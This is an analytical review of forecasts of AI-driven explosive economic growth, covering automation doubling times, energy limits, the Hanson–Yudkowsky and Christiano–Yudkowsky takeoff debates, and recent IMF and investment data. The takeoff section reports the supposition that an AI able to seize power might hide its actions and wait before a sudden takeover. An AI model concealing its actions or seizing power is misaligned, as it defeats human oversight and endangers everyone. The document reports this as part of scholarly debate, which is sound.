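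With robots and computers in place of workers, the economy could double roughly every year. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about six weeks, but the economy takes longer to double because robots and computers are only a small part of the capital it needs, and the rest takes longer to reproduce. For the same reason, output would still double in just over two years if robots and computers cost ten times as much, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's more technical series. The series describes several other estimates for full automation as similar, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought.

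Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. With no shortage of workers, it would make sense to reinvest much more. If half of output went into new capacity, output would double about every 20 months.

Total output wouldn't double in the first year, however, because the automated sector would start from almost nothing. Suppose that the sector grows at a continuous rate g, and that the existing economy also invests a fraction f of its output in it every year. If producing one unit of output a year takes k units of capital, then the automated sector catches up with the existing economy, and total output has doubled, after:

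years = ln(1 + gk/f) / g

For example, if the automated sector doubles every year on its own, k is 3, and the rest of the economy invests a tenth of its output in that sector, total output first doubles in about four and a half years. Investing a fifth instead shortens this by only one year. In Binder's detailed simulation, electricity generation similarly doubles in about four years and again in another two.

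Computer chips could slow this down. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chipmaking is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to get, that it might become the main bottleneck even with very high spending. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long waits by building extra capacity. He conceded that his calculation might miss a shortage within a larger industry. This makes his estimate more convincing for an economy that has reorganised than for the first few years.

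### What separates months from weeks

Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling assumes the production methods of 2017, which suit an economy with expensive labour and low interest rates. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers other existing methods that would suit cheap robot labour better. Companies wouldn't need offices. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since there is little reason to make a machine last thirty years when the economy will double many times in that period. Some old methods would become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947, for example, used more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months. He considers several of the adjustments quite uncertain, especially how much cheaper companies could make their machines.

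Getting much below that is hard because of the delay between making capital goods and putting them to use. Let r be the rate at which machines produce new capital, as a share of their own value per year, and let L be the delay in years. The capital that comes into use today was made by the smaller stock of machines that existed L years ago. The growth rate g therefore has to satisfy:

g = r × e^(−gL)

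The faster the economy grows, the smaller that earlier stock was relative to today's, so the same delay costs more. The table shows the effect of a three-month delay:

| Time machines take to make goods worth as much as themselves | Doubling time, no delay | Doubling time, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 months | 10 months |
| 1 month | 3 weeks | 2 months |
| 1 week | 5 days | 33 days |
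| 1 day | 17 hours | 19 days |

Three months is an optimistic estimate for building a factory. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest large plants ever built, took 168 days according to Binder and ten months according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock might finish a factory in three to six months. The average delay between adding materials and finishing the factory would then be about two or three months, because builders add materials gradually and put the last ones in shortly before the end.

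An economy whose machines take three months to build could double every two weeks only if those machines produced goods worth as much as themselves about every five hours. If the machines took two weeks to build, they would have ten days to produce that much. Anyone who forecasts that output will double in weeks therefore has to assume that almost everything, including power stations and chip factories, takes only weeks to build.

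The economy of emulated brains in Hanson's *The Age of Em* doubles about every month. Employers there can copy a trained worker and run the copy on a new computer, which removes the decades that people need to grow up and learn a trade. Binder's robot economy also avoids those decades, but it still takes about a year to double. Copying minds is therefore not enough for monthly doublings, which also require factories that reproduce far faster than today's. The 18-month doubling time in Hanson's earlier model of machine intelligence is much closer to what existing factories could support.

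Building smaller machines might shorten the doubling time. An engineer who commented on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had estimated that a machine shop with human workers could make a full set of its own equipment in about a year. He reduced this to about five weeks by assuming that the shop ran day and night, used less durable equipment, and was built at a fifth of the size. The smaller size helped most, because most industrial processes then run about five times as fast. The small machines would multiply first and build full-sized ones later. The estimate is rough, and he notes that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in this way.

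Living things reproduce faster still. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in ideal conditions fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week, duckweed in under two days, and one species of bacterium in under ten minutes. This shows that no law of physics prevents a complicated machine from copying itself within a week. But it is weak evidence about industry, because a fruit fly in a laboratory is fed its materials, whereas an industrial economy has to mine and refine them. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know the peak growth rate. They suggest only that it could be very high.

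### Whether people would invest enough

The fastest rates also assume that people reinvest everything. In his 1998 essay, Hanson calculated the return that would persuade them to save enough for very fast growth. People who expect to be much richer next year need a high return to give up consumption now. With his standard values, investors require a yearly return of 3% plus the growth rate of consumption per person. That comes to 5% when growth is 2%, and 72% when the economy doubles every year, which is a continuous growth rate of 69%.

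Investors also don't receive the whole return on a project, since others can copy the improvements it leads to. Let i be the share they do receive, and s the share of output they save. If population is constant, Hanson's equations reduce to:

growth per year = 3% × s / (i − s)

Hanson assumes, somewhat arbitrarily, that i is one-half. Output then grows 3% a year when people save 25% of it, 27% when they save 45%, and 147% when they save 49%. People never save more than half of output, however productive technology becomes. Impatience therefore roughly doubles the doubling time compared with reinvesting everything, which is close to the effect of Binder's switch from one year to 20 months. This effect is too small to explain the difference between doubling in years and doubling in weeks.

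Hanson's other condition for very fast growth is harder to meet. Returns must be high even on the worst project that anyone still thinks worth funding. A technology that makes only a few projects very profitable doesn't achieve this, because investors race to be first and start each project as soon as they expect a normal return, which uses up most of the extra profit. The technology must also improve nearly every input to production. Even free electricity generation would have little effect in the short term, because consumers mostly pay for delivery.

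Hanson concluded that no single technology seemed likely to cause such growth quickly, though many together might eventually do so. In a published comment, Nick Bostrom suggested that superintelligence together with nanotechnology would have the necessary breadth. Hanson agreed about the breadth but doubted that early breakthroughs would lead to advanced ones so quickly. Full automation would largely meet his condition, but AI that does only some jobs would not.

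### When some tasks stay slow

A worked example shows how much unautomated tasks could matter. Suppose that production uses two kinds of task, which account for 90% and 10% of spending, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and at 0.5 it isn't easy. Output, relative to its starting level, is:

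output = 1 / (0.9/x + 0.1/y)

Here x and y are the amounts of the two kinds of task, and both start at 1. If AI increases x tenfold and y stays the same, output rises 5.3-fold. If x increases a hundredfold, output rises 9.2-fold, and no increase in x can raise output more than tenfold. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, whether they take three decades or seven weeks. Spending also shifts towards the tasks that didn't improve, which economists call weak links. These tasks take up 92% of spending when x has risen a hundredfold.

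The limit is higher if people can change jobs. If everyone who did the automated tasks moves to the remaining 10%, y also rises tenfold, which gives the hundredfold gain in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, or 6.6 doublings. Binder makes the stricter assumption that more of one task can't make up for less of another at all. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he reasons, moving everyone to those tasks would let production grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years, and he expects machines to be able to do the last tasks by then.

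The economist Matt Clancy doubts that automation would happen so quickly. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu discuss a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which an invention requires many different tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced people do nothing, inventions come no faster, because the other half take as long as before. If those people move to the remaining tasks, inventions come twice as fast. If machines take over 1% of the tasks every year, but each task also requires 1% more work every year because ideas get harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%.

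Clancy thinks this describes the twentieth century well. Machines took over the work of dockers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, and people moved to other jobs, but growth didn't speed up. Faster growth would need either much faster automation or machines that can do everything.

Besiroglu accepts this but expects AI to provide one or the other. Earlier inventions each automated a small part of production and required costly changes elsewhere, while a single AI system could learn many jobs. Investors would also concentrate on the tasks that held everything else back, because those tasks would take a growing share of spending. He adds that a lasting bottleneck could lead to a larger jump later. In the example above, if x rises a thousandfold and y doesn't change, output rises only 9.9-fold. If AI then increases y a thousandfold too, output reaches 1,000 times its original level,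 which is nearly seven more doublings.

Besiroglu also argues that growth could be explosive even if AI never learned to do a quarter of all tasks. This depends on the pace of automation more than he suggests. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and all workers move to the remaining quarter, output rises 16-fold. Average growth is then 32% a year if automation takes ten years, but only 15% if it takes twenty. The elasticity is also uncertain. The plausible range that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, from 0.45 to 0.87, comes from studies of how easily American firms substitute machines for labour, which may differ from how easily one task substitutes for another.

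### Regulation and slow experiments

Clancy's main argument against explosive growth is that many small obstacles would add up. Builders need planning permission, new drugs need clinical trials, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Crops take a season to grow. People may insist on human judges or prefer live musicians. In some jobs, a robot might have to learn at the pace of an apprentice, because the training data comes from doing the job.

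*Explosive growth from AI automation* lists several ways governments could slow AI down, such as restricting large training runs, requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts, or limiting the use of copyrighted data. It judges such rules unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the potential gains are enormous and AI of a given ability keeps getting cheaper to train. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the export of some machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway. That precedent shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading to other countries, but it is weaker evidence about rules for using a technology at home, which governments enforce every day. Binder replies that countries compete, and one that allowed robots to multiply would soon have a much larger industry than one that didn't.

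Regulation could slow growth a great deal without stopping it. Suppose every new plant waits two years for a permit. By the equation for delays, an economy that would otherwise double every eight months would take about 20 months to do so, and one that would otherwise double every three weeks would take seven months. For output to double in weeks, governments would therefore have to approve new plants in weeks or not require approval.

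Experiments also take time that more thinking can't always shorten. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's models, about 22 times as much research makes technology progress ten times as fast, before ideas get harder to find. If 30% of research depends on laboratories and physical work that don't expand, the same speed-up takes about 80 times as much thinking. They also describe a harsher version, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. Ten million times as much research then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even if ideas don't get harder to find.

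Besiroglu thinks better planning would save much of the time. Engineers could launch a hundred different rockets at once instead of improving one design year after year, and simulations might replace some drug trials. Clancy considers these replies speculative. The dispute matters mostly for doublings in weeks, which would require factories that nobody yet knows how to build. Someone would first have to invent these factories and test them at the slower pace of the economy that preceded them. Binder's yearly doubling requires no new inventions once AI and robots can do the work, so the dispute matters little for it.

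If AI can do most or all of what people do, Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20%, while Besiroglu puts it at 65%. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the previous century's rate, or roughly 20% a year, for a decade or more. Output would then double about every four years. Even the more optimistic estimate is therefore for a threshold far below Hanson's growth rate.

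### Materials, energy and how long a fast mode could last

Besiroglu suggests that a shortage of some material would stop fast growth only if the material is essential, has no substitute even with much better technology, and is so scarce that great effort couldn't increase its supply by, say, a factor of ten. Few materials obviously meet all three conditions. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings, as the best ores ran out. Because mining is only about 1% of output, this would lower the maximum growth rate only slightly, from about 0.79 a year to 0.77.

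Oil is a more serious problem. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder calculates that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

Solar power could support a much larger economy than today's, but it would need a lot of copper. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that supplying a hundred times today's energy with current solar panels would take 20 billion tons of copper, about three times all known and suspected deposits. They expect better mining to make ordinary rock usable, or engineers to find substitutes. That is plausible over decades, but it is a much stronger assumption for an economy that doubles every two weeks, which would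 need that much copper about three months after reaching today's size.

The supply of sunlight gives a rough limit on how long a fast growth mode could last. People use energy equivalent to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so energy use could grow 10,000-fold, or double 13.3 times, before it matched the whole supply. If energy use grows in proportion to output, an economy that doubles every two weeks would reach that limit in about six months. It would take 13 years if output doubled every year, and 33 years at MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubling time of two and a half years.

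Energy supply would limit growth sooner. If solar panels covered a tenth of the Earth's surface and converted a fifth of the light into useful energy, they would supply only 200 times today's use. That allows fewer than eight doublings, which would take about 15 weeks at two weeks each. A tenfold gain in output per unit of energy would add only 3.3 doublings, or less than seven weeks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much energy again, enough for about 30 more doublings. But distance would slow growth. If new equipment took a year to arrive and start working, even machines that made goods worth as much as themselves every day would double the economy only about every eight weeks.

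## Whether superintelligence would appear as economic growth

Factories, energy and permits limit how fast an economy can grow, but they may not limit how fast an AI system becomes powerful. A system might learn to outthink or overpower everyone else before it had built or sold much. Past doubling times would then be of little use for predicting its rise, and growth in world output might not speed up beforehand. Hanson debated this with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, and Christiano debated a related question with Yudkowsky in 2021.

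### One economy or one project

The 2008 debate took place on blogs, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI explosively improving itself. Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-written program might suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

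Hanson argues that machine intelligence would be the next growth mode and that most of the economy would share in it. *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson 2008) argues that the first to adopt a new mode gain an advantage, but that this advantage has shrunk with each transition. When groups can't share information, a better method spreads only as the people who have it displace everyone else, but competitors can now copy it. Trade also limits the advantage. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, because their economies were so closely connected, while Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders. Growth modes have also become so fast that fewer generations fit into each doubling, which leaves less time for a lead to compound before others catch up. Hanson concludes that the next transition would bring moderate inequality rather than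 an AI in a basement taking over the world.

His IEEE Spectrum essay describes the result as an economy full of robots, in which the wealth of people who own land or businesses grows about as fast as the economy. This only requires machines to match people at most kinds of mental work, not surpass them.

A reader of Hanson's post objected that rivals can study a farm or a factory, but an AI developer can keep its code on its own servers. This differs from earlier transitions, but how much it matters depends on how long competitors would need to find the same methods themselves.

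Yudkowsky rejects the comparison with farming and industry. He accepts that past cases are the best guide to a new case with similar causes, but he thinks a mind that redesigns itself is not such a case. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, so he sees no reason for it to keep the same pace if minds running a million times as fast take over the engineering. By the same reasoning, Hanson's doubling times describe economies run by human brains and set no upper limit on what other minds could do. The nearest precedent Yudkowsky sees is the first molecule that copied itself, which nobody could have predicted by extending earlier trends.

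This is a good reason not to treat a two-week doubling time as a speed limit, but it isn't a basis for a different number. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his view supports only loose conclusions, such as that progress should speed up. Hanson replied that everything is new in some respects, and that economists have spent decades testing their ideas on systems that grow by accumulating knowledge. He also gave a probability of a quarter to a half that his own series would not continue roughly as before.

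Speed and concentration are also separate questions. Hanson expected the gains to be widely shared, but he still expected growth to become extremely fast.

### What brains show

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and people. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of online discussions, he estimates that chimps have at least 95% of the brain technology that people have, but less than 10% of the impact. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains could also build nuclear power plants. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so he infers that a small change in design can bring a huge range of abilities at once. If an AI project found such a change, it could run the design on a hundred times as many chips, whereas evolution had no quick way to make brains a hundred times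 as large.

Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimps for usefulness. A process can improve gradually at what it selects for while its side effects change abruptly, and the ability to do science was a side effect. AI companies select for usefulness directly, so he expects them to build and sell many mediocre versions first. Yudkowsky replies that this shows only that AI might develop differently. Humans are still proof that a design with very general abilities exists, and someone could find such a design before the mediocre versions have had much effect.

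Measured by output, though, the human example was gradual. By Hanson's figures, the hunting economy doubled only about nine times in two million years. Yudkowsky responds that even 10,000 years is very short by the standards of evolution, and that the equivalent for AI might be a month. But this conversion applies a ratio from one process to a very different one, and he objects when Hanson does the same.

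### What inventions show

Hanson's main example from the history of technology is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build still better ones. By 1968, his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with a head start in self-improving tools could take over the world, Engelbart's team should at least have pulled far ahead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks that even a glimpse of modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

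Yudkowsky attributes the failure to weak feedback. He thinks what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, and a better mouse does little to improve the mind of the person designing the next one. This distinction is plausible, but it means that Engelbart's case is evidence only about tools, and Yudkowsky has no comparable case of strong feedback.

He does have examples of inventions that crossed a threshold, such as the first nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. An earlier pile that was almost identical but just below the threshold would have been useless as a source of power.

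However, the growth rate of a reactor's chain reaction doesn't jump at the threshold. Just above it, the number of neutrons rises by only 0.1% per generation, which is still fast because each generation lasts a fraction of a second. Christiano argues that, similarly, AI systems should overtake human researchers when the two are improving AI at about the same speed, so the first doubling of AI abilities after that might take around a year. He sees no reason why AI systems should overtake people only once they can double their abilities in ten seconds.

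The two also disagree about AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that suddenly far surpassed earlier Go programs. Christiano says this happened because a large laboratory entered a field previously led by individual programmers. He expects few such easy gains once companies are spending heavily on every promising approach. Yudkowsky thinks the crucial approach could differ slightly from the heavily funded ones, as the Wright brothers' did, so that one project spends a billion dollars on it before anyone else has spent a hundred million.

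AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a technological jump by how many years ordinary progress would have taken to achieve it. It finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than the extremely low base rate for all technologies suggests, though AI Impacts considers the question open. The low base rate makes Yudkowsky's scenario less likely but can't rule it out, because the scenario requires only one such jump.

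### Christiano's four-year test

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from having little influence to having an overwhelming amount. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Even in this slow takeoff, output would grow by an average of 19% a year during the four-year doubling.

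His reasoning is that a slightly worse AI would be easier to build and would have almost as large an effect, so someone would build it first. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, he gave an example of how this would look. An automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of output, it adds about five percentage points to world growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. The table assumes that the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year:

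| Years since the sector reached a tenth of output | World growth over the next year, if the sector doubles every two years | World growth over the next year, if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 | 8% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% |
| 4 | 14% | 62% |
| 6 | 19% | 86% |
| 8 | 25% | 96% |

While the sector is small, its growth is hard to see in the world total. At 1% of output, it adds at most one point to world growth, which is within normal year-to-year variation. Even if the sector doubles every year, it takes more than three years to go from 1% to 10% of output. The first complete four-year doubling of world output ends about three years after the sector reaches 10% if the sector keeps doubling every year, or about eight years after if it doubles every two years.

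Neither case includes a one-year doubling, because the rest of the economy always slows total growth a little. The sector would have to grow faster to fail the test. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* suggests this could happen if AI improved gradually for years but had no major effect on the economy until it was about to transform it. GDP would then grow quickly even though the technology had improved slowly.

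A reply to the post works through a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. In the four years before that year, AI output rises from about 1% of human output to equal it. This roughly doubles the total, and growth in human output takes the increase past a full doubling, so the economy narrowly passes the test. If human output grows by 3% a year, the economy would fail if AI output grew more than about 3.2-fold a year, which is a doubling every seven months. Binder's yearly doubling for an automated economy passes easily, while his range of four to eight months for production methods suited to cheap robots spans the seven-month threshold.

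Hanson's forecast could also fail. If growth rose from 5% to 14%, 37% and then 100% in successive years, output would grow by only about 70% in the four years before the one-year doubling.

AI Impacts asks whether anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff would be historically unprecedented. Applying his test to longer periods gives a rough answer. In Roodman's series, output doubled in about a thousand years after 4000 BCE but had grown by only about 60% in the four thousand years before, so the rise of farming fails the test. It passes if HYDE's higher population estimate for 5000 BCE is used. The industrial revolution passes comfortably, since output had already doubled between 1180 and 1700. There is therefore at most one historical exception, which depends on a disputed population estimate. Christiano has put the chance that AI fails the test at about 30%.

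### Growth near 5%, then a catastrophe

Christiano's essay describes a fast takeoff as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30% in between. Yudkowsky said this wasn't his view at all. He expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Christiano pointed out that world growth was 3 to 4%. Yudkowsky is willing to argue that no four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system counts as that one-year doubling.

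He expects growth to stay on trend mainly because he thinks rules and institutions hold the economy back more than a lack of good ideas does. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but approval takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time. A company whose AI was about to end the world might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. An AI capable of seizing power would not need regulators' approval to do it. If it could hide most, but not all, of what it was doing, it would have reason to wait, so there might be no smaller attack beforehand.

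Christiano replied that the economy also contains factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mines and power lines, and that it is unlikely every country would refuse to expand them. His reply is stronger for data centres and factories than for medicine or housing. But a tenth of world output was already more than $7 trillion a year in 2019 (in 1990 dollars), so a sector of that size would have to spread well beyond a few lightly regulated industries.

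Christiano also conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds. On his account, long delays in using AI let unused ability build up, so they don't make the transition safer or more gradual.

### What world output leaves out

The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. At best, GWP measures only part of the growth in impact.

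When something becomes abundant, its price falls, and so does its weight in total output. Suppose people spend $50 on goods that AI can make and $50 on everything else. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the same purchases cost $55. If it makes them 10,000 times cheaper, they cost just over $50. Real output, measured in these baskets, rises by 82% in the first case and by almost 100% in the second. AI is a thousand times more productive in the second case, but measured output is only a tenth higher. The statistics are correct, because people still need the other half of the basket, but we can't infer from GWP how capable the AI has become.

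Goods without a price are harder to count. If a free AI tutor replaces one who charged $50 an hour, the student may learn more while measured output falls. Yudkowsky notes that even when companies charge for AI, competition can keep their earnings far below the value customers get. DeLong's fourfold allowance for new goods since 1800 suggests how large such omissions can be.

Some kinds of power are never bought or sold. The first atomic bombs changed what governments could do to one another far more than they changed world output. An AI developer could likewise keep its best system for its own research, or a government could use one to break into other countries' computers. Economic statistics would include the spending on chips and salaries but not the advantage gained. If the chance to prevent a disaster passes while AI is being used in these ways, a later rise in GWP would come too late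 to serve as a warning.

GWP can also grow quickly for reasons other than AI. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year of 10% growth that merely made up for a pandemic. He also thinks governments could double world output by opening borders and allowing more housing, which would pass a four-year doubling test without any advance in AI.

### Observations that would favour each side

In 2021, Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe, and he offered to bet on it. Yudkowsky thought 10% growth would be hard to achieve, though his model didn't strictly rule it out. He said that if AI clearly caused such growth, that would look like the beginning of what Christiano predicted. Several years of growth at 10%, 20% and then 30% would be much stronger evidence, especially if factories and power supplies were also growing.

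Ordinary growth is much less informative because Yudkowsky expects it until a sudden takeoff, Christiano expects it until the automated sector is large, and people who think AI is overrated expect it indefinitely. Another decade of 3% growth would count against an early takeoff of the gradual kind Christiano expects, but it wouldn't show that a sudden one was coming.

As Christiano acknowledged, Yudkowsky could win the bet only when the world ended, so earlier evidence would have to come from individual products and projects. Christiano predicted that the value of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would start below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. A product that went from worthless to earning $100 billion a year with no weaker predecessor would have counted heavily against him. Yudkowsky said that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for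 five years or leapt ahead in two. His view is therefore hard to refute with such evidence, but he also can't claim much credit when a jump occurs.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the gains would spread across the economy or stay with one project. If competitors match each new system within months and companies buy most of what they need from one another, the gains are spreading as Hanson expects, however fast they come. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if one project's lead kept widening because its AI was improving itself, particularly if its internal systems could do things that no product on the market could do. Outsiders would need access to those systems to check, because they could not infer such abilities from sales or GWP.

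## What current data and forecasts show

World output isn't speeding up. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). At 3.1% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Growth was faster in the 1960s and the 2000s, which come from Roodman's series here:

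| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 14 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 18 |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 20 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 23 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3.4% | 21 |

One year is weak evidence about a trend, and 2026 was unusual. War in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF estimates that this reduced growth by about 0.3 percentage points, after other supplies replaced most of the lost oil. If AI added 0.3 points in the same year, neither effect would be visible in total growth.

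AI affects the current figures mainly through spending on building it. The IMF raised its forecast slightly because of strong investment in AI infrastructure, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). In the United States, such investment accounted for 0.4 percentage points of the 2.2% growth in the year to the end of 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter (2026) in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. National accounts include a data centre as soon as it is built, whether or not it ever raises productivity. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, concludes that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution while understating its wider effects on productivity.

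### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus, whose argument about new goods DeLong adopted, proposed a more systematic way to look for acceleration. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015; final version 2021) sets out several tests that would provide "a running scoreboard". Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, somewhat below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

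In his account, the outcome depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, such as labour and energy. If it replaces them easily, producers use more of it as it gets cheaper, and growth rises. If it doesn't, spending shifts to whatever computers can't supply, and further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to the economy.

This is why capital's share of income is a useful warning sign. Suppose that the number of workers is constant, machines improve at a rate h, and the number of machines grows as fast as output. If capital's share is α, then:

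growth of output = h × α / (1 − α)

If machines improve by 10% a year, the economy grows by 6.7% a year when capital's share of income is 40%, and by 40% a year when it is 80%. Growth in Nordhaus's simulation is slower because the number of machines takes time to catch up, so it passes 20% only when capital's share reaches about 80%. Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth in the simulation accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

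Nordhaus applied six tests to American data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines substitute easily for workers (elasticity above 1) | Unclear: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No |
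| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but it is over a century from dominating |
| Productivity is speeding up in industries that use information technology | No |

He concluded that the singularity was not near, which was a fair reading of the evidence. But the dates around 2100 are much less well supported than the finding that growth hadn't yet accelerated, because they assume that machines will go on replacing workers about as easily as before. His simulation uses an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour of 1.25. At that value, the quantity of machines, adjusted for quality, would have to rise about 7,800-fold relative to labour to move capital's share from 40% to 80%. At an elasticity of 2, a 36-fold rise would be enough. AI that could do many more jobs would raise the elasticity itself, making the old trend a poor guide.

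Investment in computing has grown very quickly since Nordhaus wrote. Wachter and Wachter compare the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with all private fixed investment in the United States. The ratio rose from 3.3% in 2022 to 7.1% in 2025, and the companies' plans imply about 14% for 2026. These figures somewhat overstate the change, because the companies also spend abroad and on things like warehouses.

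However, the test concerns the stock of capital, and chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. If AI equipment lasted five years and everything else lasted twenty, a steady 14% share of investment would give AI equipment only about 4% of the stock. The test on information technology therefore looks more positive than it did, but computers are still far from dominating the economy's capital.

Firms that use AI show little sign of a productivity boom. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

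### Why forecasts differ so much

Forecasts for the coming decades differ far more than the current data do. Tom Cunningham surveyed published forecasts in October 2025. Most economists expected AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, while many AI researchers expected total growth of 3 to 30% a year. Added to the IMF's 3.1%, the economists' range implies doubling times of 15 to 22 years. The AI researchers' range implies doubling times of 2.6 to 23 years.

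Cunningham thinks the two groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about economics. The total saving from a new technology is roughly the share of the economy's costs it affects times the saving on those costs, so different assumptions about AI can lead to very different growth forecasts. If AI cuts the cost of 5% of the work by 15%, total costs fall by less than 1%, which adds under 0.1 points a year to growth over ten years. If it cuts the cost of half the work by 80%, total costs fall by 40% and the same inputs produce 67% more, which adds about 5 points a year over the same period.

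The economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the more cautious forecasters, expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years, which would shorten the world's doubling time by about six months.

Cunningham's explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, but not all of it. Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed widely about the chance of explosive growth even when both assumed AI that can do most or all of what people do. Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore bring the forecasts closer together, but would not settle how fast the economy would grow.

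### Inferring growth from investment

Another approach is to infer how much growth companies must expect for their spending to pay off. The five companies that Wachter and Wachter study spent $381 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and planned to spend about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the total will reach $1,090 billion in 2027, although none of the companies has published formal plans for that year.

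In one model, the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to the productivity of the AI sector. Under that assumption, the surge in investment implies that this productivity has jumped by a factor of about 2.7. If nothing else changes, the jump adds 5 percentage points to American output by 2030, or about 1.2 points a year, which is close to the top of the range that Cunningham found among economists.

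They then suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of happening in each of two years. There is a one-in-four chance of both jumps, which would leave the AI sector about 20 times as productive as before the first. The paper's abstract puts the extra growth by 2030 at up to 58 percentage points, though its introduction gives about 40 for the most extreme scenario. Over four years, that is roughly 12 or 9 points a year. The 50% probability is an assumption representing maximum uncertainty, so the upper end of the range is much less of a market estimate than the lower end.

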